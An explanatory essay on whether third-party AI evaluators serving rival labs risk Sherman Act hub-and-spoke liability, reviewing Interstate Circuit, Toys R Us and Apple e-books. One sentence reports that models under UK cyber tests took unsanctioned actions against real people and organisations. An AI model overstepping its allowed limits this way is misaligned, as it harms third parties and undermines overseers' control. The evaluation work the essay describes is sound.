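# Third-party AI evaluators that work for rival labs, and the risk of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy

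## Who tests rival labs' models and why antitrust law is relevant

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its claims about their safety. Evaluators include non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes. Only a few companies, the "labs", develop the most capable models, and few outsiders have the skill to test those models. One evaluator therefore often works for several competing labs and holds secrets about each that the others would value.

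Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts have sometimes found that competitors reached such an agreement through a supplier, customer or consultant they all dealt with, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Other cases concern intermediaries who passed sensitive information from one competitor to another. No court appears to have ruled on an AI evaluator in either role.

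Fear of antitrust liability already affects what labs do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together on safety will attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what the law permits. Felstead adds that the possibility of a suit can deter labs even when the fear has little legal basis. The paper deals mainly with labs that cooperate directly. A shared evaluator raises a somewhat different problem, because each lab may have a contract with the evaluator but none with its rivals.

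### The evaluators and their clients

The best-documented evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free tokens, which are in effect credit for running the companies' models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer, and all twelve concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Two cover models from both companies.

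METR's access became much deeper in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers). They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how their own staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. All four companies did this within the same four weeks. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry.

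That summer METR staff also worked on the premises of two direct rivals. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating a July incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. There they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for either job. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

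Unlike METR, which refuses payment, Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, generally charges clients market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. The firm refuses fees that depend on the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported Apollo's findings in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a model's release. METR's refusal of payment protects its impartiality but does little to settle its position under Section 1, because two parties can make an agreement in the legal sense without exchanging money.

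Contractors also do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a programme led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture mainly helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it also does business in the market where the labs compete. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers.

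Governments run evaluators too, and their legal position differs from a private firm's. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026. Its current name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which also gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has run cyber tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. During such tests the models took unsanctioned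 actions against real people and organisations, and the institute changed its evaluation protocols in response, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

| Evaluator | Labs | Who pays | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon | Donors; labs supply free tokens | Internal models, raw chains of thought, internal data, workspace at Anthropic | METR; METR; Anthropic |
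| Apollo Research | Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic | The client, at market rates | Some models before release | Apollo Research (on payment) |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Accenture and Anthropic both invest | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic |
| CAISSI (US) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | US government | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | NIST; MeriTalk |
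| AI Security Institute (UK) | OpenAI, Anthropic | British government | Models for cyber tests | MLex |

Demand for this work is rising quickly. An executive order of June 2026 asks labs to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary 30-day review (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The field is so small that six competitors looking for auditors in the same month will probably share some.

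### What an evaluator learns

The first secret an evaluator learns is that a new model exists, because a request for a test suggests that one is near completion. For this reason, METR (2026) puts even the developer's identity in its most restricted class of information, along with the capabilities of non-public models and the timetable for evaluating them. A rival could use the timetable to guess the release date, then bring its own launch forward or decide that it has time to spare. Knowing the model's capabilities would help the rival set prices and choose which products to invest in.

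Information about a rival's weaknesses and safeguards is useful in less obvious ways. A sales team could use a list of a rival model's failures. A lab that learned how weak another's safeguards were might decide that its own were more expensive than necessary, leading to the race to the bottom that evaluation is meant to prevent. Information about the pace of a rival's internal progress may be the most valuable, because it helps a lab decide how much to spend on computing power over the next few years.

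Some of this information is sensitive for security and some for competition. Anthropic makes this distinction when it says it cannot publish everything because some material could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A release date would be useful to a competitor but not to a terrorist. The opposite is true of a method for tricking a model into giving weapons advice, and customers would lose nothing if an evaluator warned every lab about the method and each lab fixed the flaw. The copies with weakened safeguards that CAISSI receives are dangerous mainly because someone might steal them. Details of how a lab trains its models are sensitive for both reasons, since a hostile state and a commercial rival could both use them.

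METR's work at Anthropic is an unusually clear example of the commercial kind. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its headline estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the METR team had also read a private version of the risk report. So a handful of people outside Anthropic know things that the company believes could speed up its rivals, and their organisation also works with those rivals.

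Antitrust lawyers call such material competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as release dates, capabilities or prices, that would change how a rival competes. Screening a report for security risks does not remove this information, because an evaluator could delete every dangerous detail and still leave in the month of the lab's next launch.

The information can also reach people outside the evaluator. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators from across the US government may also join CAISSI's tests.

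### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any commercial contract, so for more than a century the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate parties made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. The agreement is often harder to prove than the restraint. A lab that decides on its own to delay a model has not made an agreement, even if it saw a rival do the same a week earlier.

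An agreement between competitors, such as two labs promising each other to release nothing before June, is horizontal. A lab's contract giving an evaluator access to its model is vertical, because the two firms are at different levels of supply.

Courts treat the two very differently. They apply the per se rule to a few kinds of horizontal agreement, chiefly those that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Under this rule, proving the agreement is enough to show that it is illegal, and the defendants may not argue that it did no harm. Felstead lists all three kinds among the antitrust concerns that safety collaboration raises, along with the sharing of competitively sensitive information.

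Nearly everything else, including vertical agreements and most exchanges of information, falls under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh harm to competition against benefits. The Supreme Court set out the usual order of proof in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendant must then offer a reason why the arrangement helps competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

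Only benefits to competition count in that weighing, which is a problem for anyone whose purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. An evaluator in court would do better to argue that its tests give customers reliable information about what they are buying than that the world is safer when labs compete less.

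The Department of Justice can sue for an injunction against an antitrust violation. It can also prosecute serious cases such as price-fixing, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private parties can sue if the violation injured their business or property, as chatbot subscribers did in September 2026 over an alleged slowdown agreement. Their loss must result from the harm to competition. Under federal law, usually only those who bought directly from a conspirator can claim damages for an overcharge, though many states also let indirect buyers claim.

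Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive treble damages, so customers overcharged by $10 million would be awarded $30 million plus their legal fees. Each conspirator is liable for the whole sum, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), one that pays more than its share has no right under federal law to recover the difference from the others. A non-profit that depends on donations might not survive such a judgment, even if the labs had made all the profit.

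### The hub, the spokes and the rim

The image of a wheel comes from a fraud case, *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown had helped many people get housing loans with false applications, for a 5% commission. Most of the borrowers had no connection to each other. Prosecutors charged them all with one conspiracy, while conceding that the pattern was one of "separate spokes meeting at a common center". The Supreme Court added that the wheel had no rim to enclose the spokes. The evidence showed at least eight separate conspiracies that had Brown in common.

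In a hub-and-spoke antitrust case, the hub is the intermediary, each competitor and its dealings with the hub form a spoke, and the rim is an agreement among the competitors. Without a rim, there are only vertical agreements, which the plaintiff must challenge one by one, normally under the rule of reason. A rim makes the arrangement horizontal, and the per se rule may then apply. Judges and scholars disagree about how much contact between the spokes is needed to establish a rim.

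METR's pilot of early 2026 has a hub-and-spoke structure, with METR as the hub and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the spokes. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes the private reports as specific to each company. Each company approved the release of its own information and could leave the pilot without any announcement, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. By the time of publication the four certainly knew that the others were taking part, but knowing that a rival uses the same evaluator falls well short of promising that rival anything. On METR's account, the pilot therefore had no rim, which is the antitrust term for an agreement among the spokes.

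An evaluator could nevertheless harm competition in two ways, which require different proof. The first is by helping rivals reach an agreement. Suppose it tells one lab that two others will hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test if the first lab does the same, and then carries the first lab's promise back to them. The three labs have then agreed to limit what they sell without ever meeting. The evaluator can also check that each lab keeps the bargain, and cartels usually find it difficult to arrange for a trusted outsider to do that. Felstead includes an agreed pause at safety thresholds among the forms that collaboration between labs might take, so the example is not far-fetched. Even an excellent motive is no defence, as the engineers found in 1978.

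An evaluator could also pass on information that weakens competition even if the labs agree on nothing else. A lab that hears from its evaluator that its nearest rival is eight months behind may keep its prices up and put off an expensive training run. If every lab regularly receives such news, all of them may compete less hard without having promised anything about prices or releases. But a lab that learns it is behind may instead speed up, which is one reason courts usually want proof of actual harm before they condemn an exchange of information. Section 1 still requires an agreement, but it can be an agreement to exchange information, made by labs that know the evaluator is passing facts between them and accept it. An evaluator's employee who gossips without any lab's approval probably creates no such agreement.

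Many damaging leaks would therefore not violate antitrust law. If an evaluator's employee gave one lab's training method to a competitor, which used it to catch up, the first lab would lose a lead that may have cost it billions of dollars. But its customers could then choose between two strong models instead of one, and antitrust law protects "competition, not competitors", as the Supreme Court put it in *Brown Shoe v. United States* (1962).

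The injured lab could also sue the evaluator for breach of their confidentiality agreement. If the method had economic value because it was secret, and the lab had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, the lab could sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 as well. It could bring the same claim against the competitor if the competitor knew, or had reason to know, how the method had got out. A court can order the defendants to stop using the secret and to pay for the loss. If they acted wilfully and maliciously, it can also award extra damages of up to twice that amount.

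However, if the first lab wanted its information to reach the competitor, and received the competitor's in return, it has no reason to complain of a breach. Its customers would then be the ones with a grievance, but they may never learn that the exchange took place.

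## Three cases in which an intermediary was found to have organised rivals

In three cases the US government gathered enough evidence for judges to describe how a cinema chain, a toy retailer and a technology company had each organised a group of competing suppliers. All three hubs sold the suppliers' products to the public and expected to gain from the restraint on competition. The parties accepted that the suppliers had made deals with the hub, but disputed whether the suppliers had also agreed with each other and how large a part the hub had played in that agreement.

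### Interstate Circuit (1939)

In Texas in the early 1930s, new films opened at first-run cinemas, where a good evening seat usually cost 40 cents or more, and later moved to cheaper subsequent-run cinemas. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), Interstate Circuit ran every first-run cinema in six Texas cities except one in Houston. Interstate and a sister company, Texas Consolidated, together ran 109 cinemas. Eight distributors, including Paramount, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer and Twentieth Century Fox, supplied about three-quarters of the first-class feature films shown in the United States. Each chain paid more than 74% of the licence fees that these distributors collected in its territory.

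The chains were not doing well, and their managers blamed the cheap cinemas. Witnesses gave the prices of eighteen independent subsequent-run cinemas. Seventeen charged less than 25 cents for a good evening seat, and most charged 15 cents or less, often for two films.

On 11 July 1934 the chains' general manager, R. J. O'Donnell, sent the same letter to a branch manager at each of the eight distributors. He set two conditions for continuing to show their films at 40 cents or more. When a distributor licensed one of those films to a subsequent-run cinema, it had to require an evening price of at least 25 cents and forbid the cinema to show the film in a double feature. A cinema that had charged 15 cents for two films would have to charge at least 25 cents for one.

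Each copy of the letter named all eight managers as addressees, so every distributor knew that its seven rivals were considering the same demands. O'Donnell and the chains' president, Karl Hoblitzelle, then met each distributor separately. According to the court decree that the Justice Department has published, all eight accepted the conditions in four of Interstate's six cities (Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio).

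The government sued in 1936, and the trial court found a single conspiracy that included all eight distributors. Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases* points out that the court cited no evidence that the distributors had communicated with each other about the demands.

The Supreme Court upheld the finding by five votes to three. Justice Harlan Stone, for the majority, reasoned that if one distributor had imposed the new terms alone, the independent cinemas would have resented them and taken their business to the other seven. If all eight imposed the terms together, the independents would have few other suppliers, and the distributors could expect to earn more than before. Stone wrote that it "taxes credulity" to think they had all made so large a change without some understanding that the others would join.

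The contracts were also evidence of an agreement among the distributors. The distributors said they had not met to discuss the contracts because some of the terms, such as the rent for the films and the number of films, were confidential. Those terms differed between distributors, but O'Donnell's two conditions, which should have been just as confidential, appeared in the distributors' licences in identical words.

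Stone also relied on the distributors' choice of witnesses. They called local managers, who testified that they had acted independently. But the New York head offices decided whether to accept a cinema's application for films, and nobody with the authority to speak for a distributor denied an agreement in court. Stone held that once the government had offered good circumstantial evidence, the distributors had to explain it away, and he treated their silence as strong evidence against them.

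He then stated a broader rule than the facts required. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's rule, competitors form an unlawful conspiracy if they know that someone is inviting them to act together, they accept, and the plan would necessarily restrain trade, even if they never communicate with each other. This is the broadest statement of hub-and-spoke liability in the three cases, but it still requires more than knowing that a rival has signed a similar contract.

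The innocent explanation is that each distributor gave in on its own to a customer that paid nearly three-quarters of its local fees. Stone's point about the angry independents weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because losing Interstate would have cost a distributor more than losing a few 15-cent cinemas. The pattern across the cities is perhaps stronger evidence against it. One might expect eight companies bargaining separately to give way in different cities, but all eight gave way in the same four. Interstate may, however, have stopped pressing in the other two.

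Justice Owen Roberts dissented, joined by Justices McReynolds and Butler, so three of the eight justices who took part would have ruled for the distributors on the same record. The two sides had agreed on a written statement of facts before the trial, on the understanding that any further evidence would be consistent with it. The trial court then made ten additional findings, and the proof of a single conspiracy rested mainly on these. The defendants argued that several of them contradicted either the agreed statement or unchallenged testimony. Roberts agreed, and thought the proper evidence did not support a finding of conspiracy.

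Lawyers now usually cite the case to show that circumstantial evidence can prove an agreement. They less often mention the Court's second ground for its decision. As Applied Antitrust explains, a film's owner could lawfully set a minimum admission price in its own licences, but competing owners could not lawfully agree on one. The law was unsettled where an owner promised a cinema chain that it would impose a price on other cinemas, so the case seemed to depend on the rim, an agreement among the distributors. But the Court also held that each distributor's contract with Interstate was unlawful even without such an agreement, because the contract's purpose was to protect one chain from its competitors. Both cinema chains in the hub were also affiliates of Paramount, one of the spokes, which may have had its own reasons to help them.

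The trial court called Hoblitzelle one of Dallas's "finest characters", and he had taken legal advice before making the demands. The court held that neither his character nor the legal advice was a defence.

A plaintiff would probably need more evidence today. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) and *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Supreme Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. As the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), similar behaviour is not enough to meet that test. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors", which are further facts that let a court infer an agreement. The usual ones are a shared motive to conspire, conduct that would have been against each competitor's interest if it had acted alone, and an unusual amount of communication between the competitors. The plaintiff must show that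 a conspiracy is more likely than not, but does not have to rule out every innocent explanation. *Interstate Circuit* had the first two factors but not the third.

### Toys R Us (1998 and 2000)

O'Donnell's letter told each distributor who else had received it. Almost sixty years later, the manager of a toy chain did much more than that and testified about it.

Toys R Us was the largest toy retailer in the United States, with about 20% of national sales. By its own estimate in 1990, it had between 35% and 49% of sales in 18 metropolitan areas, and half or more in eight other cities. It bought about 30% of the output of the large makers of traditional toys. An executive at Hasbro, one of the country's two biggest toy makers, testified that Hasbro could not find other retailers to replace Toys R Us.

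Warehouse clubs such as Costco threatened Toys R Us. They sold goods in bulk from cheap, bare buildings to members who paid about $30 a year. Department stores and traditional toy shops marked toys up by 40% to 50% over cost, Toys R Us by about 30%, Wal-Mart by about 22% and the clubs by 9% to 14%. By 1989 the clubs stocked between 120 and 240 of the same items as Toys R Us, at prices up to 30% lower. In June 1992 Toys R Us estimated that 238 of its 497 American stores were within five miles of a club.

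Early that year Toys R Us announced a new policy to its suppliers. They were not to sell the clubs any new or advertised toy unless the clubs carried the supplier's entire line. They had to show Toys R Us any special product for the clubs first, in case it wanted the item. They could sell the clubs older toys only in special packs, which would stop shoppers from comparing prices, and clearance stock only after Toys R Us had been offered it. The policy also ruled out any discussion of prices, which may have been a lawyer's precaution.

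Up to this point the company had probably done nothing wrong. A retailer may decide alone on what terms it will buy, and announce them, even if they hurt a competitor. Robert Pitofsky, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accepted this in *Opinion of the Commission* (1998) but said that Toys R Us had gone further in two ways. First, it had asked each maker what it intended to do and negotiated the answer, which produced about ten vertical agreements to restrict what the clubs could buy. Then it had organised a boycott among the makers themselves.

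The second step became necessary because the makers were reluctant to withdraw from the clubs. The clubs were a fast-growing and profitable outlet, and a maker that withdrew would lose those sales to any rival that stayed. The Seventh Circuit's appeal decision, *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (FindLaw), describes how the retailer dealt with this fear. The retailer's president of merchandising, a Mr Goddu, testified that the company carried a message from one maker to another: "I'll stop if they stop." He named Mattel and Hasbro as two makers he had spoken to in this way. He said the company had made a point of telling each supplier that it would be talking to the others.

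Executives at the toy makers confirmed this. A Mattel executive said that the company would not sell the clubs the same items it sold to Toys R Us, and that it had decided this because its competitors would do the same. A Hasbro executive said that the company had joined the boycott because its competitors had agreed not to sell promoted toys to the clubs. The FTC found that at least seven makers had joined on the condition that their rivals did too.

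When a maker suspected another of breaking the arrangement, it complained to Toys R Us, which acted as a clearing house for complaints. These complaints are useful evidence of a rim, because makers complained in the belief that the others had taken on the same obligation. A maker that had cut its sales to the clubs only to please a large customer would still have been annoyed by a rival's sales to Costco, but it would have had little ground for complaint.

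Internal documents showed that the boycott conflicted with each maker's own goals. The makers had been trying to find more large outlets and depend less on Toys R Us, and had seen the clubs as a way to do both. In 1994, a sales executive at Tiger Electronics was still worrying about Toys R Us "dictating to Tiger" and accounting for a growing share of Tiger's business.

The sales figures in the opinion show that the policy worked. The clubs' share of all toy sales in the United States rose from 1.5% in 1991 to 1.9% in 1992, then fell to 1.4% by 1995. Both the share and the change are small, and Costco's figures are more persuasive. Between 1991 and 1993, its sales of all products grew by 25% and its toy sales by 51%. After the boycott took hold in 1993, its toy sales fell by 1.6% while its total sales grew by another 19.5%, so a general slump in its business cannot explain the fall. Ordinary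 items, which shoppers could compare with those in other stores, went from more than 90% of the Mattel toys the clubs bought in 1989 to none by 1993.

But these numbers would look much the same if every maker had given in to Toys R Us separately. Although they are good evidence of harm, they are only weak evidence of a rim, which is what the FTC commissioners disagreed about. Commissioner Orson Swindle agreed with his colleagues that Toys R Us had made vertical agreements that harmed competition, and he supported the parts of the order that dealt with them, but he thought the evidence of an agreement among the makers was too weak.

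Toys R Us made a similar argument on appeal, asking why a maker would risk its best customer for a few extra sales at the clubs. The argument has some force, because a maker can give in to a powerful customer on its own and prefer that its rivals do the same, without promising anything. But the testimony of the people involved counts heavily against it. The makers had asked for assurances about their rivals before they would act, the retailer had obtained and delivered those assurances, and executives at two of the makers gave the rivals' conduct as their reason. If the retailer's buying power had been enough by itself, Goddu would not have needed to carry messages. On the evidence in the appeal decision, the majority's view is stronger than Swindle's.

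The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's order in 2000. It called the case a modern equivalent of Interstate Circuit, but stronger because there was direct evidence of the communications, which the 1939 case lacked. The ruling was a limited endorsement of the FTC's findings of fact, because a reviewing court asks only whether substantial evidence supports them. The judges conceded that some of the evidence fitted the retailer's account and that reasonable people could differ about the facts.

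The FTC had condemned the boycott under both the per se rule and the rule of reason, and had condemned the vertical agreements separately. It also rejected the retailer's main excuse, that the clubs were free-riding on services such as advertising that only Toys R Us provided. The makers had paid for almost all of the advertising. In 1994 Toys R Us spent $199 million on it, but its own net share was $750,000.

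Besides forbidding the boycott, the FTC's order barred Toys R Us from helping its suppliers reach any agreement with each other about sales to a retailer, and from asking them for information about their sales to discount stores. The FTC evidently regarded the hub's knowledge of each spoke's dealings as part of how the boycott worked, since without it the retailer could not have checked which suppliers were keeping to the agreement.

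### The Apple e-books case (2013 and 2015)

Toys R Us and Interstate were defending their market positions, whereas Apple used the suppliers' dislike of the leading retailer to enter a market.

That retailer was Amazon, which had launched its Kindle e-reader in 2007 and accounted for about 90% of e-book sales by late 2009. It bought e-books from publishers at a wholesale price and set the retail price itself. For many new releases and bestsellers it charged $9.99, roughly what it had paid or slightly less. Six publishers produced more than 90% of the *New York Times* bestsellers, and they feared that readers would come to think of $9.99 as the proper price of a book. None believed it could change Amazon's pricing on its own. About once a quarter, their chief executives discussed the problem over dinner in private rooms of New York restaurants, without lawyers present.

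Apple planned to announce the iPad on 27 January 2010 and wanted to announce an e-book store with it. Eddy Cue, the executive in charge of its online stores, had about two months to sign up the publishers. At his first meetings with them, in mid-December, he told each one that Apple was negotiating with the others and would open the store only if enough of them joined. He also said Apple could sell new releases and bestsellers at $12.99 to $14.99.

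Apple then proposed to sell e-books as the publishers' agent. Each publisher would set its own retail prices and keep 70% of each sale, and Apple would take 30%. Apple added price caps because it expected the publishers to charge more than readers would accept. After some bargaining, the cap was $12.99 or $14.99 for most new books and rose to $19.99 for the most expensive hardbacks. Apple also planned at first to require the publishers to move every other retailer, including Amazon, to the same arrangement. Its lawyer replaced that demand with a most-favoured-nation clause (MFN), which required a publisher to match in Apple's store any lower price that another retailer offered on a new release.

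Such clauses are lawful in many contracts, but with this one, signing with Apple made sense for a publisher only if Amazon gave up control of its prices. Take a new hardback with a list price of $25, for which Amazon paid the publisher about $12.50 per e-book. In Apple's store the e-book could cost at most $12.99, of which the publisher would receive 70%, or $9.09. (The Second Circuit gives $8.75, apparently by mistake.) If Amazon went on charging $9.99, the clause would force Apple's price down to $9.99 too, and the publisher would receive only $6.99 for each copy sold through Apple. That is a little over half what Amazon paid, and the $9.99 price would remain. No publisher could make Amazon give up control of its prices without the others.

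Cue said that "any decent MFN forces the model". Apple also assured each publisher that all would get the same terms, told them it would not go ahead unless five of the six signed, and kept them informed of how many had done so. At the trial, Cue said he had wanted to remove the publishers' fear of facing Amazon's retaliation alone.

On 20 January, in the last few days of the negotiations, John Sargent, the head of Macmillan, told Amazon that it could choose between the old wholesale terms and an agency contract. Over dinner that night, Cue explained to Sargent that signing with Apple would leave him no real choice but to move Amazon to agency terms. Sargent still had doubts the next day. Cue spoke to the heads of Simon & Schuster and HarperCollins, who supported the plan, and asked Sargent to talk to both. Sargent spoke to one for eight minutes and the other for fifteen. Minutes later he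 rang Amazon to say that Macmillan would sign an agreement requiring it to deal with Amazon on agency terms.

Penguin's chief executive would join only if four other publishers did. After a twenty-minute call from Cue, he rang Simon & Schuster, and Penguin signed that afternoon. When HarperCollins held out, Cue asked Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, to tell its parent company that three publishers had already signed "so there is no leap of faith here". Between 19 and 21 January, the heads of the five publishers that eventually joined called each other 34 times. The trial judge found that such calls were unusually frequent throughout the negotiations with Apple. Random House, the sixth publisher, preferred its wholesale terms and did not join.

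The day after the iPad's launch, Sargent flew to Seattle and told Amazon to accept an agency contract or wait seven months for Macmillan's new e-books. Amazon responded by removing the buy buttons for all Macmillan books, printed and electronic, from its site. Executives at Hachette and Penguin sent Macmillan messages of support. Amazon knew it could not hold out against five of the six publishers, and it had agreed terms with Macmillan by 5 February. Apple watched the other negotiations closely. When Penguin fell behind, Apple cut some Penguin books to $9.99 in its own store, as the clause allowed. Penguin completed its deal with Amazon in June.

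Prices rose quickly to the caps. In the first five months, the five publishers priced 85.7% of their new releases and 96.8% of their bestsellers on the Kindle at the cap or just below it. An expert for the Justice Department found that between February 2010 and February 2011, the publishers' average price rose by 24.2% for new releases, 40.4% for bestsellers and 27.5% for other e-books. The average across all their e-books rose by 23.9%, less than in any of the three groups, presumably because readers had shifted towards cheaper books. Another of the government's experts found that the publishers sold 12.9% fewer e-books in the two weeks after the switch than in a comparable period before it.

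Apple's experts replied that the average price of all e-books had fallen over two years and that sales had kept growing. This was true, but both trends had begun before Apple arrived, as small publishers with cheaper books entered the market and more old titles became available. The experts did not try to separate those trends from the effect of the contracts. Random House offers a rough comparison. It sold through the same retailer in the same months on the old terms, and its prices for new releases and bestsellers hardly changed. It is not a perfect control because it had chosen to stay out, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the contracts why only the other five publishers' prices jumped.

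The Justice Department and 33 states and territories sued in April 2012. All five publishers settled. Apple went to trial and lost in July 2013, when Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had organised a conspiracy to raise prices. On appeal, Apple barely disputed that the publishers had acted together. It argued that it had made a series of separate contracts, each in its own interests, and had at most unwittingly helped the publishers' scheme. It also argued that the emails and calls were ambiguous when considered one at a time.

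The Second Circuit rejected this by two votes to one in June 2015. Judge Debra Ann Livingston wrote that a court must look at a conspiracy as a whole, and that a company that joins an agreement for its own reasons has still joined it. Apple had offered contracts that it knew were attractive only if the publishers acted together, and had then helped them to do so. Livingston stressed that agency contracts, price caps and most-favoured-nation clauses are not unlawful in themselves. They were part of the evidence in this case because they gave the publishers a reason to act together.

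The judges disagreed about the legal test. Judge Dennis Jacobs, in dissent, accepted that Apple had deliberately organised a conspiracy among the publishers. By Livingston's account, he argued that Apple should still face the rule of reason because it stood at a different level of the market from the publishers. Under that rule Apple could have claimed credit for bringing competition to a retail market that Amazon dominated. Livingston answered that the test depends on the kind of restraint, not on who took part. The publishers had fixed prices with each other, so the per se rule applied to everyone who had knowingly joined. She rejected the idea that a powerful rival can justify a cartel, calling it "marketplace vigilantism".

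Jacobs had a reasonable point about Amazon's power. A new retailer that had to match prices at or below cost would have lost money on the most popular books. But his argument would be much stronger if a conspiracy had been the only way into the market, and the evidence does not support that. Barnes & Noble had launched an e-reader and store in November 2009, two months before Apple's announcement, and Google was planning to enter on wholesale terms.

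Judge Raymond Lohier agreed with Livingston that the per se rule applied, but he did not join the part of her opinion that considered the rule of reason. Apple asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* urged the Court not to, and it declined in 2016. The ruling binds the federal trial courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and judges elsewhere may choose whether to follow it.

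The split matters most to a hub that had a respectable reason for what it did. Jacobs would let the hub put that reason to the court if it amounted to a benefit for competition. The majority would not allow this once the plaintiff had proved that the spokes fixed prices and that the hub knowingly helped. When the decision came out, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in *Second Circuit Affirms Apple's Liability for Per Se Unlawful E-Book Price-Fixing Conspiracy* that knowing participation is unlawful whatever the company's role or its reason for joining.

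### What supplied the rim

The type of evidence varied a good deal between the cases. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement almost entirely from a letter, a set of contracts and the distributors' incentives, while Judge Cote could trace the publishers' agreement almost hour by hour.

| Evidence | Interstate Circuit | Toys R Us | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hub told each spoke about the others | Every letter named all eight distributors | The retailer was talking to all its main suppliers, and each would stop if the others did | All would get the same terms; regular news of how many had signed |
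| Promises that depended on rivals | None proved directly | At least seven makers joined on condition that rivals did | Penguin wanted four others to join; Apple wanted five of the six |
| What a spoke stood to lose by acting alone | Business from independent cinemas | Sales through a growing outlet | Income on each e-book, and Amazon's goodwill |
| Change from earlier practice | New minimum price and ban on double features | End of sales of ordinary toys to the clubs | Move from wholesale to agency terms within months |
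| Contact among the spokes | No evidence of any | Messages and complaints went through the retailer | 34 calls in three days, and shared news of talks with Amazon |
| Witnesses | Those who would have known did not testify | Executives of the hub and of two spokes described the exchange | The judge disbelieved important denials by Apple and the publishers |

In each case the spokes knew that the hub was making the same request of their rivals, and each spoke would have been worse off if it had agreed and its rivals had refused. In the Toys R Us and Apple cases, the hub also passed reassurance from one spoke to the next. This makes the findings of conspiracy in those two cases much more secure than the one in Interstate Circuit, where the main innocent explanation was never properly ruled out.

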